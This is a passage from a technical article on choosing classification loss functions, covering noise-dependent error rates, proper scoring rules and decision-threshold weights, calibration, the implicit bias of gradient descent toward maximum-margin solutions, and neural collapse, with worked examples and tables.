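The square-root rate comes from near-ties, so data with few near-ties should have a faster one. The simplest assumption that limits near-ties is Massart's noise condition, under which the difference θ between the class probabilities never falls below some fixed value. The earlier example in which every email was either 90% or 10% likely to be spam satisfies it with θ = 0.8. Since ψ is convex, a wrong prediction then adds at least θ × ψ(0.8)/0.8 to the excess loss, which for the logistic loss is 0.46θ. The rate is therefore linear, and an excess loss of 0.01 limits the excess error to 0.022, compared with 0.14 for arbitrary data.

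Tsybakov's noise condition is less strict. It allows near-ties but requires them to become rare as θ approaches zero. Suppose that θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a fraction c of inputs have θ below c. Let R be the excess square loss. Each wrong prediction costs θ², which is at least cθ wherever θ is above c, so mistakes at those inputs add at most R/c to the excess error. Mistakes at the remaining inputs add at most c × c. The total is

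excess error ≤ R/c + c²

and we may choose whichever c gives the smallest bound. If R is 0.0001, the best c is about 0.037 and the bound is 0.004, compared with 0.01 for arbitrary data. In general this bound is proportional to R^(2/3), which lies between the square-root and linear rates. Halving it takes a cut of 2.8 times in the excess loss instead of four.

*Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) derives improvements of this kind for restricted models and gives the first ones for more than two classes. *Beyond Tsybakov* (Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gets the same rates from a weaker assumption. This assumption depends on how a particular classifier differs from the best possible one, so it can hold even when Tsybakov's fails.

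A developer can't verify any of these conditions without knowing the true class probabilities, but can often make a reasonable guess about whether they hold. The square-root rate hardly matters for classifying photographs that almost everyone would label the same way, but it may matter for predicting the next word of a text.

The case for piecewise-linear losses, such as the hinge loss, is weaker when few inputs have nearly tied classes. If the excess square loss decreases in proportion to 1/n, and the noise is low enough that the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss, then the excess error also decreases in proportion to 1/n. With the hinge loss, the error would decrease more slowly if the excess hinge loss still decreased only in proportion to 1/√n, but low noise can speed up learning with the hinge loss too.

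The bounds also leave out the computation needed to reduce the excess loss. On a convex problem, the standard guarantee after T steps of gradient descent is an excess loss proportional to 1/T for a smooth loss and 1/√T for the hinge loss. The square root in the smooth loss's bound turns 1/T into 1/√T, so both losses give the same guarantee for the error rate. Nesterov's accelerated method improves the smooth loss's guarantee to 1/T², which becomes 1/T after the square root. A smooth loss with the worse growth rate can therefore reach a given error guarantee in fewer steps than the hinge loss.

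These step counts don't apply to deep networks, whose training problems are not convex. For these networks, difficulty in training can easily outweigh the growth rate. Mean absolute error, for example, has a linear rate but did far worse than cross-entropy in the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier.

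## Which losses reward accurate probabilities?

Growth rates describe how a lower loss reduces the number of errors. The grower in the first section also needs accurate probabilities, and a classifier that makes few errors can still estimate them badly. Whether training favours good estimates depends on which reported probability has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose that an email has probability η of being spam and a classifier reports the probability p. Let ℓ₁(p) be the loss if the email is spam and ℓ₀(p) the loss if it is not. The expected loss is

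L(η, p) = η ℓ₁(p) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(p)

A loss is proper if the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability p equals the true probability η, whatever η is. It is strictly proper if every other prediction gives a higher expected loss.

Cross-entropy is strictly proper, because a wrong report always adds a positive Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Brier loss is 2(1 − p)² for spam and 2p² otherwise, so its expected value is 2(p − η)² + 2η(1 − η). The classifier controls only the first term, which is zero only when p = η. (Many authors count just one of the two classes, which halves the loss.)

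The table shows how much each reported probability adds to the expected loss, compared with reporting the true probability of 0.7. Absolute error is 1 minus the probability given to the true class.

| Report | Cross-entropy | Brier | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.999 | 1.46 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.18 | −0.12 |

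Cross-entropy and the Brier loss are both lowest in expectation when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, but cross-entropy penalizes extreme overconfidence much more. If one of two classes has a true probability of 0.7, raising its predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the expected cross-entropy by 1.31 and the expected Brier loss, summed over both classes, by 0.10.

Absolute error is improper. Its expected value is η − (2η − 1)p, which falls as p rises whenever η is above 1/2, so the best report is 1 whether the true probability is 51% or 99%. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) notes that a classifier trained on an improper loss converges to a distorted version of the true probability even with infinitely many examples. The distortion from absolute error can't be reversed, because every true probability above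 1/2 leads to the same report, but some others can. Under generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.5, the best reports are proportional to the squares of the true probabilities, so 0.7 becomes 0.84, and taking square roots and rescaling recovers 0.7.

### Savage's representation

Savage (1971) showed that every proper loss comes from a convex function. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) uses this result to organise the two-class losses.

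For a fixed report p, the expected loss L(η, p) is a straight line in η, running from ℓ₀(p) at η = 0 to ℓ₁(p) at η = 1. Let H(η) = L(η, η) be the expected loss of an honest report. If the loss is proper, the line for each p lies on or above the curve H and touches it at η = p. The curve is therefore concave, and the line is its tangent:

L(η, p) = H(p) + (η − p) H′(p)

Setting η to 1 or 0 gives ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, so H determines the whole loss. In the other direction, the tangents of any concave H define a proper loss. If G = −H, which is convex, the cost of a wrong report is

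L(η, p) − H(η) = G(η) − G(p) − (η − p) G′(p)

The right side is a Bregman divergence, the height of G at η above its tangent at p. For the Brier loss, G(p) = −2p(1 − p). With η = 0.7 and p = 0.9, the divergence is −0.42 + 0.18 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.08, as in the table. For cross-entropy, G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

With more than two classes, G is a convex function of all the class probabilities. Setting G to the sum of p_k log p_k gives cross-entropy, and setting it to the sum of p_k² gives the Brier loss. Each suitable convex function gives a different proper loss, so requiring properness narrows the choice but still leaves many options.

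### Ignoring the probabilities of the wrong classes

Statisticians call a loss local if it depends only on the probability given to the true class. Cross-entropy is local, but the Brier loss also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.5. Cross-entropy is 0.69 however the other half is divided. The Brier loss is 0.5 if one wrong class gets all of it and 0.375 if two wrong classes share it equally.

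With three or more classes, cross-entropy is the only smooth, strictly proper loss that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability p_y given to the true class y, up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of any constant. A local loss has the form g(p_y), so its expected value is Σ_k η_k g(p_k), where η_k is the true probability of class k. At the predicted probabilities that minimize the expected loss, moving a little probability from class j to class k leaves it unchanged to first order, so η_j g′(p_j) = η_k g′(p_k). If the loss is proper, this equation holds when the predictions equal the true probabilities, which gives η_j g′(η_j) = η_k g′(η_k). With at least three classes, any two positive probabilities that add up to less than 1 can occur together, so x g′(x) must be the same for all x between 0 and 1, and g(x) must be a multiple of log x plus a constant.

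With two classes, the predicted probabilities are always x and 1 − x. The resulting restriction on the loss is weaker and allows the Brier loss, which is also local when there are only two classes.

The comp-sum losses in the earlier sections are all local, so with three or more classes cross-entropy is the only strictly proper one among them. This is a stronger argument for cross-entropy within that family than the comparison of error bounds, but it does not count against the Brier loss. Whether a loss should ignore how probability is divided among the wrong classes depends on the use. For example, a doctor may care whether the remaining probability went to one serious illness or to several minor ones.

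### Every decision threshold has a weight

For anyone choosing a loss, the most useful result about proper losses connects them to decisions. Suppose the grower discards an apple when its reported probability of being rotten is at least c. This is the right rule if discarding a fresh apple costs c and keeping a rotten one costs 1 − c. In the first section's example, c was 1/11. Let ℓ_c be the cost of the grower's decision. Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper loss with no penalty for perfect predictions is a weighted sum of these costs over all thresholds:

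loss = ∫₀¹ w(c) ℓ_c dc, where w(c) = −H″(c)

If a rotten apple is given a probability p of being rotten, growers whose thresholds c are above p wrongly keep it, at a cost of 1 − c each. The loss is therefore the integral of (1 − c)w(c) from p to 1. If w(c) is always 4, this gives 2(1 − p)², the Brier loss. If w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), it gives −log p, which is cross-entropy. The table also includes the exponential loss, with its scores converted to probabilities.

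| Threshold c | Brier | Cross-entropy | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 101 | 508 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 1,001 | 15,800 |

The weights explain why the two losses treat false certainty differently. Reporting a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 leads to wrong decisions only at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where the two losses have fairly similar weights. Reporting 0.999 also leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 0.9 and 0.999, which cross-entropy weights very heavily.

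The zero-one loss puts all its weight on a threshold of 1/2, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Reid and Williamson prove that a loss is strictly proper exactly when minimising it leads to the right decision at every threshold. Classification calibration, which the consistency theory requires, is the same condition at a threshold of 1/2 only.

A developer who knows roughly where the threshold will be can therefore compare the weight each loss puts there. Cross-entropy suits a screening test that must separate risks of 0.1% from risks of 1%, while training with the Brier loss uses less of the model's capacity for such distinctions. Developers can also mix losses, since adding two strictly proper losses adds their weights. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a small model whose users compare its output probability with a threshold, was trained on a mixture of cross-entropy and the Brier loss.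 Its developers included the Brier loss because it limits the penalty for rare confident errors.

### Matching the loss to its later use

If the weights describe the eventual decisions, the obvious plan is to train on a loss with the same weights. *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, a University of Tartu doctoral thesis (Komisarenko, 2026), tested this plan on two-class problems where the developer does not know the exact costs of errors.

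Komisarenko treats the costs as random. If the developer can describe the likely thresholds with a probability distribution, the expected cost of the classifier's decisions is a proper loss, up to a constant. When the total size of the costs is independent of the threshold, the weight w(c) is proportional to the density of that distribution. Komisarenko mostly used Beta distributions, whose density is proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). Beta(1,1) gives the Brier loss, and the weights approach those of cross-entropy as α and β approach zero.

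The experiments used pairs of similar classes from two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with enough added noise to keep accuracy below 90%. Komisarenko trained networks on 63 Beta losses and tested them under 99 different assumptions about costs. The loss that matched the test's cost assumption was rarely the best and often not competitive. Beta(25,25) did best overall and ranked among the top ten losses for 53% of the combinations of dataset and cost assumption.

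Komisarenko then compared classifiers trained with Beta(25,25) and with cross-entropy on nine datasets, after recalibrating both on held-out data. Beta(25,25) gave higher accuracy on eight of them, including the bird-versus-frog images, where it reached 74.7%, compared with 72.2% for cross-entropy. It also gave lower test cross-entropy on eight datasets, even though the other classifiers were trained to minimize cross-entropy.

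Almost all the weight of Beta(25,25) lies between thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65, so an example with a predicted probability of 0.1 or 0.9 barely affects training, whether the classifier is right or wrong about it. That may have helped because the images were deliberately degraded, and no classifier could recognise some of them. The result may not carry over to cleaner data or to more than two classes, and Beta(25,25) was selected using validation data from six of the nine datasets. The matched losses failed even though no loss could beat the one that equals the test measure if data were unlimited and optimisation perfect. With limited data, the effect of the loss on training can therefore matter more than its agreement with the test.

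### Converting scores to probabilities

A network produces scores, so training on a proper loss also requires a way to turn a score into a probability. Statisticians call the function from probabilities to scores a link, and Reid and Williamson call a proper loss combined with a link a composite loss. The weights determine which probability errors are costly, and the link affects how easily training can correct them. If ψ is the link and y is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the other, the gradient with respect to the score is

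(p − y) × w(p) / ψ′(p)

The link is called canonical if ψ′ equals w. The gradient is then p − y, and the loss is convex in the score. The canonical link for cross-entropy is log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid. For the Brier loss, whose weight is constant, the canonical link is linear, and training on raw scores with the square loss uses this link. Squared error learns slowly through a sigmoid, as described in the section on cross-entropy's history, because the sigmoid pairs the Brier loss with cross-entropy's canonical link. The drawback of the linear link is that a large score corresponds to a "probability" above 1.

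Reid and Williamson also show how to read probabilities from a margin loss φ. If a smooth φ is a proper loss in disguise, a score of s must stand for the probability

p = φ′(−s) / (φ′(−s) + φ′(s))

A score s converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the sigmoid, under the logistic loss and 1/(1 + e^(−2s)) under the exponential loss. A score of 1 therefore means a probability of 73% after training on the logistic loss but 88% after the exponential loss. Applying the ordinary sigmoid to scores from AdaBoost, which minimizes the exponential loss, would give probabilities too close to 50%.

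For the hinge loss, the formula gives 1/2 for every score between −1 and 1, and it gives 1 for every score above 1. The best score for every probability between 1/2 and 1 is exactly 1, where the formula does not apply because the loss has a kink. Users who need probabilities from a support vector machine usually fit a sigmoid to its scores on held-out data, a method called Platt scaling.

Requiring convexity limits the choice of weights. Reid and Williamson prove that a loss that is convex in the input to the sigmoid must give a threshold of 0.01 at least 12.8 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5. Cross-entropy gives the 0.01 threshold 25 times as much. The Brier loss weights both thresholds equally and Beta(25,25) gives the 0.01 threshold practically no weight, so neither is convex when used with a sigmoid. A developer who requires a convex loss with a sigmoid must therefore accept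 a strong emphasis on extreme probabilities. There is less reason to require convexity for a deep network, because its training problem is not convex anyway.

### Is one proper loss better than the rest?

If the model can represent the true probabilities, they minimize every strictly proper loss, so all these losses lead to the same classifier. Reid and Williamson point out that asking which surrogate loss is best makes sense only for a restricted model. They argue that two convex proper losses can then be incommensurable, meaning that each leads to fewer errors than the other on some problem.

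In one example, the input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is restricted to predictions of the form p = αx, with α between 0 and 1. Loss A has the weight 1/c and loss B has the weight 1/(1 − c). Suppose the probability of the positive class is x². Loss A is lowest at α = 0.67 and loss B at α = 0.82. The classifier predicts the positive class when αx is above 1/2, which means when x is above 0.75 under loss A and above 0.61 under loss B. The error rate is 19.8% under loss A and 20.8% under loss B.

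The paper prints different error rates, 35.8% and 30.3%, because it places the switch at α/2 instead of 1/(2α). With the switch in the right place, loss A also wins on the paper's other problem, so the printed example does not show a reversal. A small change produces one:

| Probability of the positive class | Error rate with loss A | Error rate with loss B |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| x³ | 25.0% | 15.7% |

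In the second row, loss A is lowest at α = 0.5, so the classifier never predicts the positive class. Loss B is lowest at α = 0.66, so the classifier switches its prediction at x = 0.76, close to the ideal 0.79.

The two losses are therefore incommensurable, as Reid and Williamson concluded. This leaves open whether some third loss beats both on every problem, and they only conjecture that no convex proper loss is best everywhere. They suggest adapting the loss to the problem by searching over weight functions and checking the error rate, much as Komisarenko later did.

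### Does training on a proper loss give calibrated probabilities?

Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability occur. Training a classifier on a strictly proper loss does not always make it calibrated, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. Many people expect it to, because the true probabilities are calibrated and minimize the expected loss. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library, has made this claim for logistic regression.

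In their counterexample, inputs of the first class are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and inputs of the second from −1 to 3, with both classes equally common. The probability of the second class is 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth curve to these steps. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives 79% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 50%, and 83% at x = 1.1, where it is 100%. The model could instead predict 50% for every input, which would be perfectly calibrated but have higher cross-entropy.

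Błasiok and colleagues give a weaker condition for calibration than reaching the global minimum of the loss. Suppose a classifier gives some emails a 70% probability of being spam, but only 60% of them are. Changing every prediction of 70% to 60% would lower the expected value of any strictly proper loss. A classifier is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when replacing every instance of one predicted probability with another never lowers its expected loss, even if that loss is far from the minimum.

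For a version that allows small errors, they consider only gentle adjustments, in which the amount added to a report never changes faster than the report itself. The post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment can lower the loss. For squared error, (p − y)², they prove that

(calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × calibration error

The calibration error here is a smoothed measure. If a classifier reports a 70% chance of spam for every email and 60% are spam, its calibration error is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01. A similar result holds for cross-entropy when the adjustments are made to the scores. Unlike most bounds on the error rate, this one involves a gap that a developer can estimate by fitting a simple correction to held-out data and measuring how much the loss falls.

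The result suggests two requirements for calibration. The model must be able to incorporate simple corrections to its own output, which a deep network can do with an extra layer and logistic regression cannot. Training must also lower the loss on new data, not just on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues use the second requirement to give a heuristic explanation of why the image classifiers of around 2017 were overconfident. Those networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Later networks were trained on far more data, and many of them were well calibrated. Regularisation can also help, and *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a guarantee for the common L2 penalty.

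The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single number chosen on held-out data and never changes the predicted class. Another approach is the focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. This loss is improper. With γ = 2 and a true probability of 0.7, a prediction of about 0.58 minimises the expected loss. Komisarenko proves that the focal loss equals a proper loss applied after a fixed correction, which with two classes is close to multiplying the score by a constant. Because the focal loss favours less confident predictions, it can offset a network's overconfidence, which may be why networks trained on it are often better calibrated than those trained on cross-entropy. Temperature scaling can make much the same correction without changing the training loss.

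More recent evidence from language models fits the theory. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict text, using cross-entropy, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which uses a different objective, and when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A model that reasons first may not be able to predict its final answer when it starts writing, so it has no simple correction to learn during training.

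A low proper loss doesn't by itself show that a classifier is calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes that a complex model can achieve a low loss through accuracy alone, and that different proper losses can rank the same models differently. Suppose one classifier always gives the true class a probability of 0.6, while another gives it 0.99 on 92% of examples and 0.001 on the rest. The first has a lower cross-entropy than the second (0.51 against 0.56) but a higher Brier loss (0.32 against 0.16).

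Calibration is difficult to check directly when there are many classes. A common method puts similar predictions into bins and compares each bin's average prediction with how often each class occurred. Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026), in *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*, point out that the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of classes. If each probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible predictions for three classes and 92,378 for ten. Most experiments therefore check only the probability of the predicted class, which leaves errors in the other probabilities undetected.

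Calibration also depends on the labels the classifier learned from. In *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, Sarkar (2026) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits with 40% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones, then tested them on correct labels. The average difference between confidence and accuracy was 0.39 for cross-entropy, at least 0.35 for three other losses (two of them strictly proper), and only 0.03 for absolute error, which is improper. Proper losses reward probabilities that match the training labels. Those labels were right 60% of the time, so the best probability for the correct digit was about 0.6, but the networks classified about 92% of the test images correctly. Absolute error pushes the probability of the most likely digit towards 1, which happened to be closer to the networks' accuracy on the correct test labels.

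## Does the loss matter once a model fits its training data perfectly?

A large network can often classify every training example correctly, whichever of the usual losses it is trained with. Many settings of its weights achieve this, and they can give different predictions on new inputs. The one that training reaches depends on both the loss and the optimiser. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others its implicit bias.

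Two classifiers can fit the same training data perfectly and still disagree on new inputs. Suppose the training set has one example with label +1 at (2, 0) and one with label −1 at (0, −1). A linear classifier without an intercept gives them margins of 2w₁ and w₂, so any two positive weights classify both correctly. The ratio w₁/w₂ sets the angle of the boundary and therefore determines the predictions on other inputs. For example, a new input at (3, −2) has the score 3w₁ − 2w₂, which is positive if the ratio is above 2/3 and negative if it is below.

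The square loss has a single minimum here, at the weights (0.5, 1), where both scores equal their targets. The logistic and exponential losses never reach zero at finite weights, so the weights keep growing during training and only their ratio can converge.

### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the direction of the weights settles. They assumed that some linear classifier makes no training errors, and that gradient descent minimises the logistic loss with a small fixed learning rate and no penalty on large weights. After t steps the weights are then

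w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the first term comes to dominate and the boundary turns towards the one that ŵ defines. This is the maximum-margin separator, whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. A support vector machine that allows no training errors finds the same boundary, but it does so by explicitly minimising the length of the weights, which the logistic loss ignores. The starting weights and the learning rate do not affect the limit. Soudry and colleagues prove a similar result for softmax cross-entropy with any number of classes.

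In the example, ŵ is (0.5, 1), which puts both points at a distance of 0.89 from the boundary. With the exponential loss, very small steps and starting weights of zero, the two margins are log(1 + 4t) and log(1 + t), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The factor of 4 arises because the first point is twice as far from the origin, which doubles both its gradient and the effect of each weight change on its margin. For large t, this factor only adds log 4 to the first margin. That becomes negligible compared with log t, so the ratio w₁/w₂ approaches 0.5.

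The last column of the table is for a loss that falls more slowly. This loss equals 1/m for margins m above 1 and 2 − m below that.

| Training time t | w₁/w₂ with the exponential loss | w₁/w₂ with the 1/m loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.794 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.550 | 0.794 |
| 10¹² | 0.525 | 0.794 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.794 |

Both classifiers classify both training examples correctly from the first step. But under the exponential loss, the prediction at (3, −2) changes from +1 to −1 at about t = 60, while under the 1/m loss it stays at +1 permanently. The decision boundary learned with the 1/m loss also ends up closer to its nearest training example, at a distance of 0.78.

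The difference comes from the tail of the loss, which is how it falls at large margins. Under the exponential loss, an example with margin m influences the weights in proportion to e^(−m), so an example with a margin of 10 has 7.4 times the influence of one with a margin of 12. If the weights double, the margins become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to 55. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary determine its direction almost alone, as they do in a support vector machine. Under the 1/m loss, influence is proportional to 1/m², so the ratio is 1.44 at any scale and the more distant example continues to affect the boundary. For the same reason, as the weights grow, an exponential tail cancels the effect of multiplying an example's loss by a constant, such as extra weight for a rare class.

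*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version: under some technical conditions, gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction if the tail vanishes faster than every power of m. This also holds for linear networks with many layers. With a polynomial tail, such as 1/m, gradient descent may reach a different direction. The hinge loss doesn't guarantee the maximum-margin direction either, because its gradient is zero once every margin reaches 1, so the stopping point depends on the starting weights. In the two-point example, training on the hinge loss from zero stops at the maximum-margin weights (0.5, 1), but training from (2, 0) stops at (2, 1) because the first example already has zero loss.

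A loss with a polynomial tail can still keep most examples away from the boundary. In *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, Shamir (2020) considers losses that equal m^(−b) when the margin m is large. Let γ be the distance from the best boundary to its nearest example. Once the training loss is low enough, at least 90% of the examples lie further than (γ/2) × 0.1^(1/b) from the boundary. For b = 3, this distance is about 0.23γ.

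### Does the slow convergence matter?

Under an exponential tail, the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the shortfall from the largest possible margin falls only in proportion to 1/log t. In the example, the total loss at t = 1,000,000 is about 0.000001, yet the ratio of the weights is still 10% above its limit. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why a network can keep improving after its training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and followed its results on images held back for validation:

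| Epochs | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement came while the network was still misclassifying some training examples. The last 2,000 epochs lowered the validation error by only 0.02 percentage points, so any late growth in the margin had almost no practical value here.

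The validation loss more than doubled while the error fell, because the network's growing weights made its wrong predictions more confident. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for developers who care only about the error rate, but the rising loss means that the predicted probabilities got worse, which matters to anyone who uses them. Temperature scaling may repair much of that damage.

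For linear classifiers, Shamir shows that slow convergence to the exact maximum need not hurt accuracy. Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1 and that some boundary keeps a distance of at least γ from everything the data distribution can produce. After T steps of gradient descent on n examples, the error rate on new data is at most about

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Once T reaches n, further training hardly changes this bound. A large margin is enough for good accuracy, and the classifier doesn't have to reach the largest one. At t = 1,000,000 in the two-point example, the distance to the nearest point is already 98% of the maximum.

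Nacson and colleagues prove that, with a fixed learning rate, no other loss tail in the family they study gives faster convergence than the exponential one, which they suggest may be why practitioners prefer losses with exponential tails. Changing the optimiser affects the speed far more than changing the tail. If each step divides the gradient by the current loss, and the learning rate shrinks as 1/√t, the shortfall in the margin decreases as (log t)/√t instead of 1/log t.

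They also tested a similar method, which divides the gradient by its length, on a 28-layer network with cross-entropy. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 6.9%, compared with 9.9% for plain gradient descent. Ordinary training on small batches, with momentum and a penalty on large weights, had an error of 4.5%, which rose to 7.8% without momentum and the penalty. These differences, all under one loss, are larger than most of those Hui and Belkin found between cross-entropy and the square loss.

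### When every training example is a support vector

In the two-point example, the square loss leads to the same boundary as the logistic loss only because there are so few examples. If we add a third example with label +1 at (4, 0), no weights can give all three examples their target scores. The square loss is then lowest at weights (0.3, 1), because the old weights would give the new point a score above its target. The logistic loss still leads to a ratio of 0.5, because the new point is not among the nearest to that boundary.

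With enough features, the square loss again leads to the maximum-margin separator. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, studied linear classifiers with many more features than training examples. Many weight vectors can then match every target exactly, and gradient descent on the square loss, started from zero, finds the shortest of them. The maximum-margin separator is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The two vectors are equal if every training example is a support vector, meaning that its margin under the maximum-margin separator is exactly 1.

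This happens easily in high dimensions because random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. If the training inputs were exactly perpendicular, we could change each example's score without affecting the others. Raising any margin above 1 would then only lengthen the weight vector, so the shortest solution would give every example a margin of exactly 1.

Muthukumar and colleagues prove the result for features with a Gaussian distribution and mean zero, and for a model without an intercept. If the d features are independent and vary equally, and the labels are fixed independently of them, then

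d > 10n log n + n − 1

is enough for all n examples to be support vectors with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For 32 examples this means about 1,140 features, and for 1,000 examples about 70,000. They give another condition that covers every possible labelling at once and allows the features to vary by different amounts. It is much stricter, and with 32 examples and equally varying features it requires more than 18 million of them.

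Their experiments suggest that these requirements are far from necessary. One illustration used 32 evenly spaced points, 10% of them mislabelled, and 16,384 features, which were waves of different frequencies. They gave the kth feature a weight of 1/k^m. For m below 2, every point was a support vector and the two methods gave the same function. For larger m, a few low frequencies dominated and the methods no longer agreed, although the number of features was the same. A developer therefore can't tell from the number of parameters alone whether the methods will agree, because agreement also depends on how evenly the data vary across the features.

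Under these conditions, the hinge, logistic and square losses all give the same classifier, provided the optimiser finds the maximum-margin solution for the hinge loss. This is consistent with the example of eight points on a circle, where the square loss got four classes wrong. That model had only two features, so it could not give every class its target score.

Lai and Muthukumar (2023), in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, show that gradient descent on a broad family of other convex losses approximately reaches the same solution, the shortest vector that matches the labels. The two-point example suggests why, since the 1/m loss gave a different boundary there only because one point was twice as far from the origin as the other. If perpendicular inputs all have the same length, their margins grow at the same rate under any margin loss. In high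 dimensions, random inputs have nearly equal length when their features are independent and vary equally.

The test measure still matters. Muthukumar and colleagues identify cases where the classifier's error rate approaches zero as the amount of data grows, while its squared error is no better than that of a model that always predicts zero. Its scores have the right sign but are far too small. In other cases, the losses can lead to the same solution and that solution classifies badly.

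### Neural collapse

Results for fixed features do not show whether the loss matters for a deep network, which learns its features. Researchers have therefore studied the features that different losses produce. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse, which appears when training continues long after a network has fitted its data. The last layer's features for all training examples of a class converge towards their mean. The class means move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from one another. Measured from their common centre, three class means form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and with ten classes the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean, so the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to an example's features.

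*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) examines which losses lead to this arrangement. It considers cross-entropy, the focal loss, a rescaled square loss and label smoothing, which applies cross-entropy to a softened label. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others.

Their analysis replaces the network with a simplified model in which the optimiser can choose the last-layer features of each training example freely, subject to a penalty on large features and weights. If the classes are equally common and there are fewer classes than features, the best solutions under cross-entropy, label smoothing and the focal loss all show neural collapse. Earlier papers proved similar results for the square loss. The solutions can differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

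The proof relies on the fact that, for a fixed sum of the true class's leads over the other classes, each of these losses is lowest when the leads are equal. With three classes, leads of 2 and 2 give a cross-entropy of 0.24, while leads of 1 and 3 give 0.35. Making the leads equal for every class at once produces the symmetric arrangement.

Zhou and colleagues also show that gradient descent should find it easily. In the simplified model, every local minimum of cross-entropy, label smoothing and the square loss is also a global minimum. For the focal loss, they prove this only where the true class has a probability of at least 0.21.

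They then trained real networks of four widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 800 epochs. At twice the standard width and after 800 epochs, all four losses gave nearly the same test accuracy. With narrower networks or shorter training, the accuracies differed noticeably. Developers with enough compute to train a wide network for a long time may therefore gain little accuracy from a different loss, but those with less compute can't assume this.

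The simplified model cannot explain the similar test accuracy by itself, since it contains no images. Shuffling the training labels at random would not change the model's optimal features, but a network trained on those labels would be useless. Any explanation has to include how a real network maps new images to features, and Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that features of test images do not collapse. The theorem also allows the scale of the scores to differ between losses, so two networks with the same accuracy can have very different confidence. Zhou and colleagues did not test how well the features transfer to other tasks, where Kornblith and colleagues found large differences between losses.

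### Label smoothing arrives sooner

Even if two losses lead to the same solution, training may reach it faster with one than with the other. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, compared the two methods on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. They trained for 800 epochs without altering the training images, using a smoothing level of 0.05. With label smoothing, training and test errors fell faster, and neural collapse appeared sooner and became more complete. The final test error was lower than with cross-entropy.

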